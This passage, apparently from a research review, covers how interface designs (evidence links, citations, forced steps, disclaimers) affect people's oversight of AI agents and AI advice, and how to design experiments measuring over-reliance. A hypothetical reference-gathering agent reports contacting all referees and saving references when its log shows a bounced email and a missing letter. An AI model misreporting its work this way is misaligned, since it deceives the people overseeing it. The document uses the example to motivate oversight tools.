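Fourteen people each checked four answers with HANSEL and four with a more standard display that showed the answer, source links and a list of steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and they had to correct those.

| | Standard display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the right answer when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
| Gave the right answer when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
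| Average time, for tasks answered correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time and people found the work easier, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. The figures for wrong answers correspond to 17 and 19 correct results out of 28, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, as it did with the redesigned display for Magentic-UI. Zhang and colleagues observed that some people mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, without looking closely at whether it had taken them correctly.

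Links to evidence have two limits that a reader may not notice. First, the software can pick the wrong pages. On the 96 tasks, HANSEL found 86% of the pages that the researchers considered relevant. Second, a link can lead only to something the agent found. A reader can use it to confirm that an apartment costs $700 a month, but not that the agent looked at every cheaper one. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

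Better organised displays can also make information easier to find. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about what agents had done, such as how long a step took or which files an agent had produced. With AgentGUI, which separates an agent's activity into a timeline, a feed of actions, files and technical messages, people averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right. With an existing dashboard, they averaged 145 seconds and got 80% right. But people knew from the questions what to look for, and were also directed to where the information was in the quiz. Someone overseeing an agent usually has to notice a problem before asking about it, and Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

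For the manager, suppose the reference-gathering agent finishes with "I contacted all three referees and saved the references." According to the log, it sent three emails, but one came back as undeliverable. Two referees replied, and the agent saved only one of their letters. A more useful display would put the results next to the request and link each to its evidence:

| Requested | What the log shows | Evidence |
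|---|---|---|
| Contact three referees | 3 emails sent, 1 returned as undeliverable | Open the emails and the delivery notice |
| Save their references | 2 replies received, 1 letter saved | Open the replies and the saved letter |
| Not specified | The agent took the email addresses from the CV | Open the CV at that line |

Software can fill in the first two rows from the email system without relying on the agent's account. The manager can then see that one referee never received the request and that one letter is missing. She can check the address on the CV before she holds the missing references against the supervisor.

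## Adding sources and checking steps

A link from "3 emails sent" to the emails helps the manager only if she opens it. Designers can give readers material to check an answer against, such as citations, or add a step that makes them think before accepting the answer. Both approaches can take time and can lead readers to reject good advice along with bad.

### Citations and trust

Many chatbots put small numbered citations after their statements. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how these citations affect trust. The 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website, which returned ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences. They were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Some of those with citations got web addresses relevant to the answer, while others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants'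 questions. An address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over the number.

On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. The researchers found the relevant pages by searching Google for matches to each finished answer, so even those pages were not the source of the answers.

Ding and colleagues say that random citations also raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, citations raised ratings by 0.39 points, but this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. A rough 95% interval for that remaining gain, calculated here from the published figures, is about −0.1 to 0.3. The researchers compared random citations directly with no citations only for answers whose citations people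 had checked, and found no significant difference.

The 0.27 is puzzling too. People checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers with citations, so most ratings in the random group came from people who had not seen that the address was irrelevant. The analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, so chance differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

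People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between groups, because participants chose which citations to check and may have checked some because they already doubted the answer. Ding and colleagues expected the lower ratings, since their theory treats checking as a sign of low trust. To learn whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to pick at random which answers people must check.

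Readers also counted as "checking" a source if they only hovered over a citation number and saw a web address, and the experiment did not score whether the answers were right. It shows that citations can increase trust in answers, but not that they help readers judge whether an answer is right.

### Sources and explanations together

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how sources affect people's decisions. In its preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an invented AI called Theta, either alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both the explanation and the links. Each person saw each of these four formats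 twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

The d′ values, which measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, are calculated here.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Average time when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 63 seconds |
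| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 86 seconds |

Two of the d′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost nine percentage points. A product whose readers need to catch errors might therefore show the sources first and let readers open the explanation afterwards, although the study did not test that order.

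Compared with the answer alone, sources added about 11 seconds per question when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. They also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92).

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and accepted Theta's answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but did not click were right 24.2% of the time. As in the citation experiment, people chose whether to look, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

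How well the result would carry over to a product depends partly on the quality of the product's sources. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened them could often discover that Theta was wrong. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues in which AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate citations and made unsupported statements. Links to poor sources could give readers the extra confidence without helping them find the error.

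Everyone also saw some answers with sources and some without. In written comments, 29 people said they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. This contrast would exaggerate how much sources raise acceptance of right answers and hide some of their effect on wrong ones. When every answer has links, readers have no unsourced answers to distrust.

### Contradictions and follow-up questions

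Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

The contradictions arose naturally, on three questions that may have been easier than the others. The comparison still suggests that some readers notice a visible contradiction. But about 70% of the time, people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, so designers can't rely on readers to find contradictions unaided. Software could highlight the two conflicting statements, as Kim and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this. Designers of reasoning summaries should also check that the summariser doesn't hide contradictions.

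In a smaller study, the same researchers encouraged people to question the AI. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then tried again with suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases, they gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some people said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is poor evidence because a model can repeat a mistake. The sample is too small to show that follow-up questions never help, but a "challenge this answer" button could mainly reassure people.

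### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that people think it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied the idea to AI advice before chatbots were common. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for one that had less but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time.

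Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to complete one of three steps:

- Answer first, then see the suggestion and revise their answer if they wished.
- Wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image.
- Click a button to ask for the suggestion.

The analysis covers 199 people, who each used two of the designs. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to remove, with the three steps combined.

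| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced steps clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that when its suggestion was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and 67% if they had a forced step. This difference is approximate, and Buçinca and colleagues did not report it. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, forced steps would lower overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

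People rated the designs with forced steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

The researchers also warn that forced steps may mainly benefit people who enjoy effortful thinking. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly at giving the complete answer, which required both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

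### What later experiments add about answering first

Experiments on AI advice now routinely ask participants to answer before they see the advice. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this, as did the hiring experiment described earlier, so the over-reliance they found occurred even though participants had answered first.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), answering first gave people little protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. The study had 108 people make 20 decisions each about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they ended up with a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they corrected it at a similar rate, in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

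Nobody in the hiring experiment or this one saw the AI's answer straight away, so neither experiment shows that answering first has no effect. A fair test with a language model would randomly assign people to answer first or to see the AI's answer straight away, and keep the advice the same. There is also little evidence on having people ask for the advice. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a button that revealed the reasoning had no clear effect, but the groups were small.

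### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three additions to GPT-4o's advice on 400 people. Everyone answered four questions alone, then saw the advice and answered again. Two were hard logic problems from the US law school admission test, and two asked how many beans were in a jar. The researchers varied the advice so that people received both good and bad advice.

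One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw it with uncertain words, those to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, in red or pink. A third saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which option it favoured. The control group saw ordinary advice.

The table gives the results for the logic problems when the advice differed from the person's first answer. The d′ values and the second column were calculated for this report from the published rates.

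| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, and so did leaving the answer unstated. Both also appear to have reduced how often people followed right advice, although those drops were not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' own measure, which is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

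That success needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the same measure on the bean problems. It was also identical on every answer, so it could not show which answers were wrong. To get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, people would have had to examine the advice more carefully, but the time they spent on it was the closest to the control group's. Bo and colleagues expect long-term users of a product to learn to ignore the disclaimer.

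None of the additions significantly improved people's final accuracy on the logic problems. Across all groups, people got 36% of these problems right alone and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either their own or the advised one was right.

The bean problems show under-reliance more clearly. In these problems, the version with no stated answer gave the steps of the estimate but left out the last calculation. If any move towards the AI's estimate counts as following it, people followed bad advice 57% of the time, down from 85%, but followed good advice only 67% of the time, down from 91%. Many apparently ignored the advice rather than do the calculation. People given this version also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original question, as the control group did.

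People rated all three versions less helpful than ordinary advice. They also considered the highlighted advice less accurate and said it gave them less confidence, so highlighting did worst. Coloured words are also a poor guide to doubtful facts, because a model may assign a low probability to a word when several others would fit equally well, and a high probability to a false date.

People's confidence did not help them notice their mistakes. On the logic problems, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they chose correctly between the advice and their own answer.

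### Evidence without a verdict

Hiding an AI's recommendation doesn't stop its advice from favouring one answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that when a system recommends an option and then justifies it, people are left to accept or reject the recommendation instead of comparing the options themselves. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which a person chooses which options to consider and the system supplies evidence for and against each one, without having to recommend any.

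For the warehouse supervisor, the manager might ask about inviting him to an interview and see this:

| For | Against | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| One referee describes six months on the planning desk. | The post requires three years of planning experience, and the CV lists two. | What he did in 2023 |

She could then ask for the same lists for applicant 21 and compare the two.

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that people who received evidence for and against their hypotheses decided more accurately and over-relied less than people who received a recommendation, though they under-relied slightly more. Their software calculated how strongly each piece of evidence counted, whereas a language model that writes such lists may omit a point or give a trivial one as much space as an important one.

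Two-sided arguments are a milder version because they can appear beside the AI's answer. They looked promising in the small exam experiment by Palod and colleagues but, like two-sided summaries, they can make lopsided evidence look balanced.

Leaving out the AI's recommendation makes most sense when the reader can judge the evidence well. If the AI is right about 80% of applicants and the manager, working from the lists, is right about 70%, she will make 20 fewer correct decisions in 200 than if she had followed its recommendations. A compromise is to show her the evidence first and the recommendation after she has decided, although she may then be reluctant to change her mind.

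### Questions that prompt reflection

An AI system can also ask the reader questions, such as "What would you need to know about 2023 before rejecting him?" Such questions may point her to a gap in the evidence without arguing for either side. They are harder to skim past than a disclaimer, but they take more effort to answer.

Chen, Luo and Sra tested AI-written questions as one of six additions in their diabetes experiment. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers suspect that the questions demanded too much thought and may even have lowered performance.

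The result is weak evidence against reflective questions in general, because only 18 people received them, and only after they had answered twice, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. The paper is inconsistent about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy, so it would be unwise to rank the six additions. A better test would have people answer one specific question before they see the recommendation.

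### Choosing what to add

A step that is worthwhile for one file may take too much time across 200. If the manager has to wait 30 seconds for every recommendation, she loses 100 minutes. If she waits only for the 20 files with a page missing, where the AI is often wrong, she loses 10. Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommend saving forced steps for the few cases in which they are likely to improve the decision. Those cases have to be identified in advance by some sign, such as missing documents or a low confidence score, if such scores have proved reliable on past cases.

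The table matches each addition to the problem it is meant to solve. The under-reliance ratings are judgements based on the experiments above, several of which tested the relevant design only once.

| Problem | What to add | Cost | Risk of under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader can't easily check a claim | A link to the passage that supports or contradicts it | About 11 to 30 seconds per question in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and unearned confidence if nobody opens it | Low if the sources are good |
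| The reader overlooks a contradiction | A mark on the two conflicting statements | Not tested | Moderate if the software often marks sound statements |
| The reader adopts the AI's view before looking at the evidence | Her own answer first, in selected cases | An extra decision each time | Moderate, since she may cling to her first answer |
| The reader accepts answers out of habit | A short wait or a button, in selected cases | Up to 30 seconds, and a more complex product | Moderate, and most harmful when the AI is nearly always right |
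| A new user doesn't expect errors | A short disclaimer | Very little time, but lower ratings for helpfulness | Low at first, though the benefit is uncertain and may fade |
| The reader doesn't know which part is doubtful | A sentence that names the doubtful fact, in place of coloured words | One more sentence to read | Moderate if the system expresses doubt about many right answers |
| The reader sees the case for only one option | Evidence for and against each option, with the verdict left out or shown later | More reading and a harder decision | High if the AI judges better than the reader |
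| The reader doesn't consider what is missing | One specific question before the recommendation | More effort, with no proven gain | Unknown |

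## Designing the experiment

A company should find out whether its display needs any of these checks before adding one. Suppose its screening software shows a reasoning summary beside each recommendation, and the company wants to know whether the summary makes people accept more wrong recommendations. It can test this with a fairly simple experiment, but each design choice has a benefit and also distorts the results in some way.

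The company first needs applications for which the right decision is known. Nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so the company writes four entry requirements, such as three years of planning experience, and prepares some files that meet all four and some that don't. The AI recommends "invite" or "reject" for each file, and participants make the final decision. The main outcome is the false acceptance rate.

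### Four comparison groups

Software assigns each participant at random to one of four groups. The results in this table are invented.

| Group | What participants see | Share who make the AI's wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The file | 35% |
| Answer only | The file and the recommendation | 50% |
| Filler | The same, plus text as long as the summary that gives no reasons | 57% |
| Summary | The file, the recommendation and the reasoning summary | 60% |

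False acceptance is 10 points higher in the summary group than in the answer-only group, which answers the company's question. The other two groups help explain the result. People without AI have no recommendation to accept, but 35% of them make the same mistake, so the recommendation alone adds 15 points. Adding filler raises the rate by another 7 points, which suggests that most of the summary's effect comes from the presence of text, regardless of what it says.

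People in a no-AI group neither get help nor expect it, so comparing them with AI users can't separate the effects of the two. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a way to do so. Participants solved word puzzles, and researchers sometimes told them that an AI was adapting the difficulty to them, although the difficulty never changed. The company could also falsely tell some participants that an AI had prepared their files, but would have to explain the deception afterwards.

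The filler could be a summary of a different applicant, which has the right style, but participants may notice the mismatch and distrust the AI. The real summary would then look more persuasive than it is. A description of the vacancy is less likely to cause this problem, but it sounds less like reasoning. The company should ask a few people beforehand whether the filler seems odd.

Detecting the 3-point gap between the filler and summary groups would also take more than 4,200 independent judgements of wrong recommendations per group, compared with about 385 for the 10-point gap between the summary and answer-only groups. A company with a limited budget should drop the filler group before weakening the main comparison.

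### Keeping everything else the same

The answer-only and summary groups should differ only in the summary. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In that study, AI models stood in for human readers and judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was. Their average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 when they had only the forecast and basic data. It rose to 3.81 when they also had the weight of each factor and the forecasting program's past accuracy, and to 3.92 when a written explanation was added to those figures. The final increase of 0.11 was not statistically significant.

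To keep the model and answers the same for every participant, the company can run the AI once on each file and save its recommendation, reasoning trace and summary. This avoids the change of model that made Fernandes and colleagues' results on full traces hard to interpret. However, participants can't ask follow-up questions, so the results apply to reading a display, not to having a conversation with the AI.

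The recommendation should also appear at the same moment in each group. If the summary group has to wait while text scrolls onto the screen, the wait may make people think harder. But the extra time people spend reading a summary is part of its effect, so the company should record that time and let people move on when they like.

### Natural or planted errors

Natural errors are wrong recommendations that the AI made by itself. They come with the summaries that real users would see, so they are the best guide to what the product does. But an AI makes most of its mistakes on difficult files. If people accept fewer wrong recommendations than right ones, they may have spotted the errors or just been less sure about difficult files.

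Planting errors solves this problem because the company can show the same file with a right recommendation to some people and a wrong one to others, which keeps the difficulty equal. The company also knows exactly where each error is. Lim and colleagues checked by hand that each altered solution contained only the intended error. They also asked participants to name the type of error from five options, three of which never applied, to distinguish people who had found the error from people who were only suspicious.

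Introducing errors deliberately makes the material less realistic. A planted error may contradict the rest of the summary and be too easy to find, while a model told to argue for a wrong answer may write something more one-sided than an ordinary summary. Selecting material can also distort the results. Lim and colleagues probably ended up with mostly easy problems, because they kept only those that the model solved in every format.

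A compromise is to run the AI many times on each file and keep the files it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Every error is then one the AI made itself, and can be compared with a correct recommendation on the same file. These will mostly be files on which the AI has low confidence, so the results may not apply to mistakes it makes every time.

### How many recommendations should be wrong

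Only wrong recommendations provide data on false acceptance. If each participant has to judge four wrong recommendations, and each file takes a minute and a half, the share of recommendations that are wrong determines how long the session lasts.

| Share wrong | Files per person | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 20 | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 80 | 2 hours |

The most efficient design therefore makes half of the AI's answers wrong. Palod and colleagues give another reason for this split, which is that people who accept every answer look like good judges if the AI is almost always right. This is a problem when judgement is scored by accuracy, but not when it is scored by the false acceptance rate, which counts only the wrong answers.

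If the AI fails more often in the experiment than it does at work, participants may notice and become warier than they would be at work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how the error rate affects reliance. Each of 577 participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

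Bids clearly fell as the tool's failures rose, but the fall was modest. Between one failure and five, bids dropped by 6 cents, while the tool's expected value would have dropped by 20 cents if its record had carried over fully to new diagrams. Success also depended on participants' own instructions to the tool, so they had reason not to rely on the record alone. They also saw the failure rate stated on screen, whereas the manager would have to work it out herself.

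In the screening experiment, it is reasonable for the AI to be wrong on 20% of the files, because that matches its usual error rate. Participants should not find out after each file whether they were right, since they would then learn about the AI faster than in ordinary use. A company that has time only for short sessions can use files on which the AI is wrong 50% of the time, but it should then treat the difference between groups as more informative than the false acceptance rate.

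### Whether participants can verify the answer

The company also has to decide whether to show the application file beside the recommendation. Palod and colleagues chose problems too hard for their participants. They argue that people who can work out the answer themselves may ignore the explanation, which would hide its effect.

Their approach isolates how persuasive a display is, but it removes one of the main ways a display can help, which is by pointing readers to something they can check. A summary that states "the CV lists two years of planning experience" is useful only to someone who has the CV. Participants should therefore have the CV, as the manager does.

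The company must then make sure that people can find the errors. It can give the files to a separate group with plenty of time and no AI. If 90% of them decide correctly on the files where the AI is wrong, the files contain enough evidence to find the errors. If only half do, a high false acceptance rate is weak evidence of careless reading. Online participants may also ask another chatbot for the answer. Anthis and colleagues blocked pasting into their study for this reason, although that doesn't stop someone from typing a question on their phone.

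### What participants earn

Online participants don't face the consequences of a bad decision, such as a poor hire, so researchers often use money to give them a reason to avoid mistakes. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results, and 8 didn't mention payment.

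Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for how payment affects reliance. Someone who cares only about money and effort will accept the AI's answer without working on the problem when

chance that the AI is right ≥ chance of being right alone − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a participant is right 75% of the time when she reads the file herself, the AI is right 70% of the time, and she values the effort of reading a file at 1 cent. If a correct answer earns 5 cents and a wrong one has no penalty, the threshold for following the AI is an accuracy of 0.75 − 1/5 = 0.55, so she follows it. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, the threshold rises to 0.75 − 1/50 = 0.73, so she reads the file. Raising the reward would therefore change her false acceptance rate even with the same display.

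Holstein and colleagues also tested the effect of payment by asking 180 people to identify objects in distorted images with an AI's help. Everyone could earn the same maximum. One group received 6 pence for each right answer, and accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the task 50.5% of the time. A second group received 3 pence for each right answer, plus another 3 if they chose to solve the image themselves, and accepted the suggestion without trying only 13.0% of the time. A third group, which could earn a larger bonus only on images where the AI was unsure, did so 19.9% of the time.

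The size of these drops is uncertain because the averages give more weight to participants who behaved consistently. Simple averages of the published rates for three types of image are about 48%, 21% and 33%. Payment made a large difference under both methods of averaging.

It also changed behaviour in an unwanted way. People in the second group chose to "solve" the image and then gave the AI's own answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the first group. Some had surely worked out the same answer themselves, but others wrote that they gave the AI's answer to collect the bonus.

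The simplest way to pay participants in the screening experiment is a fixed fee plus the same bonus for every correct final decision, however they reached it. A bonus for passing an accuracy target works badly. For example, Kaur and colleagues cite a study that paid $5 extra to people who got more than 65% right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a participant could earn that bonus by accepting all of its answers.

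Paying the same for each correct decision treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. If the company thinks that inviting an unqualified applicant is worse than missing a good one, it can pay more for correctly rejecting an unqualified applicant. It should explain the payment scheme before the first file, check that participants understand it, and keep it the same in all groups.

### One judgement or a before-and-after pair

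Participants can see the recommendation straight away and decide once, or decide first and then revise after seeing it. Most of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the second approach.

Researchers need to record participants' answers before showing them the AI's, so they can tell whether it changed anyone's mind. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that started with the right answer dropped it for the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. But when one of the AIs backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time.

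The 1.7% is not a false acceptance rate, though, because it leaves out every mistake that a team and the AI made together and, as described, its denominator includes cases in which the AI's advice was right. Asking for a first answer also makes people think about the file before they see the recommendation, a check that many products don't have.

The company wants to know what happens when the manager sees the recommendation immediately on opening a file, so its participants should judge once. The no-AI group's decisions then show what people would have decided unaided on average, but not what any one person would have decided.

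### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in false acceptance from 50% to 60%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. If all judgements were independent, the number needed in each group would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 judgements of wrong recommendations

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two products are the variances of yes-or-no judgements at acceptance rates of 50% and 60%, and 0.1 is the rise the experiment is designed to detect.

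Judgements by the same person are not independent, because someone who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next. If each person judges four and the correlation between them is 0.2, the required number goes up by a factor of

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

The company now needs 385 × 1.6 = 616 judgements per group, or 154 people judging four wrong recommendations each. If each person judged eight, it would still need 116 people per group.

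By this standard, many published experiments are small. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group, with four wrong answers each. Under the same assumptions, they had about a 20% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. They would have needed a rise of about 24 points for an 80% chance. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants, or about 77 per group if there were four groups.

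A summary's effect also varies from file to file. It may make one wrong recommendation much more convincing and have no effect on another. Suppose the effect averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across files. If everyone judges the same four wrong recommendations, the average effect on those four could easily be 5 points higher or lower than the average across all such files. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this error, because they would all see the same four.

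The solution is to prepare a larger pool and show each person four wrong recommendations drawn at random from it. The table shows how many people each group then needs, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Wrong recommendations in the pool | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 4 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 716 |
| 20 | 254 |
| 40 | 192 |
| 100 | 167 |

Forty problems is a sensible target, since using 100 would reduce the number of people needed in each group by only 25. Palod and colleagues' mix of shared and randomly drawn problems is a compromise. The shared problems make the groups easier to compare, and the randomly drawn ones make the result depend less on a few hand-picked problems.

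### The statistical model

A mixed-effects logistic model can analyse all the judgements together while allowing for differences between people and between files. "Logistic" means that it predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a participant accepts the recommendation. For the answer-only and summary groups, it is

log-odds of accepting = β₀ + β₁ × summary + β₂ × right + β₃ × summary × right + person + file

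The odds of accepting are the share accepted divided by the share rejected, so 60% acceptance gives odds of 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. "Summary" is 1 for people who see the summary and 0 for the others. "Right" is 1 when the recommendation is right and 0 when it is wrong. The "person" and "file" terms allow acceptance to vary between people and between files.

When the recommendation is wrong, "right" is 0 and the terms with β₂ and β₃ disappear, so β₁ measures the summary's effect on false acceptance. A rise in false acceptance from 50% to 60% corresponds to a β₁ of about 0.41.

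β₃ is the display-by-correctness interaction, which tests whether the summary changes people's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose people in the answer-only group accept 80% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, and the summary raises the second figure to 60%. The meaning of that rise depends on what happens to the right ones. These values leave out the differences between people and files.

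| Right recommendations accepted with the summary | β₃ | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.41 | People tell right from wrong less well |
| 86% | About 0 | People accept more readily but discriminate equally well |
| 90% | +0.41 | People discriminate better, despite accepting more errors |

If the company replaces the logistic curve with the bell curve used for d′, the interaction becomes the change in d′ itself.

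Researchers sometimes test a display's effect separately for right and wrong AI answers, find that only one effect is statistically significant, and mistakenly conclude that the display matters only for that kind of answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, which was statistically significant, and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, which was not. The gains differ by 12.1 points, but a rough 95% interval for that difference, calculated here from the published p-values, runs from about −3 to 27 points, so the help may have worked equally well on both kinds of question.

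Testing an interaction takes more data than testing a single effect. If acceptance of right recommendations stays at 80% while acceptance of wrong ones rises from 50% to 60%, detecting the difference between those changes takes about 636 independent judgements of right recommendations and 636 of wrong ones per group. Detecting only the rise in acceptance of wrong recommendations takes about 385 independent judgements of wrong ones per group.

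The model above still assumes the summary has the same effect on every file. The company should let that effect vary by file, and let people differ in how well they tell correct from incorrect, or the model's intervals will be too narrow. Lukassen and colleagues ran a version of this check on their own results and report that their main conclusions held.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Four groups make six pairs, so comparing every pair on five outcomes (false acceptance, correct acceptance, confidence, trust and time) takes 30 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be 79%.

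Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers can't pick the most striking comparison afterwards. The company should name one main comparison, between false acceptance when readers see the summary and when they see only the answer. It should also state the number of participants, the statistical model, and the reasons it will exclude anyone, such as failing an attention check.

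Preregistration lets readers tell which ideas a study set out to test and which came later. Anthis and colleagues predicted that an AI's failures on easy tasks would put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that was not significant. They reported the failed prediction, then found signs of an effect among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, and labelled that result exploratory.

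Other planned comparisons need a correction for multiple testing. With the Holm method, which Lukassen and colleagues used, researchers start with the smallest p-value and compare it with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. They compare the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If three comparisons have p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.200, the first passes because it is below 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.017. The second fails because it is above 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025, although it would have been significant if tested alone.

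### When the result is not significant

If the company finds no significant rise in false acceptance, it can't yet conclude that the summary is harmless, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a rise. Only an interval estimate shows which effect sizes remain possible.

In the exam experiment, one of Palod and colleagues' tables gives a false acceptance rate of 54.2% with the answer only and 51.0% with a summary. Assuming the same within-person correlation as before, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −21 to +14 percentage points. The summary could therefore have prevented almost two-fifths of false acceptances or added about a quarter more.

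Lukassen and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. On the forecasting task, the AI judges were right 41.7% of the time when they saw only the figures and 39.2% when they also saw an explanation. The explanation multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.48. With a baseline of 41.7%, that interval corresponds to an accuracy between about 25% and about 51%.

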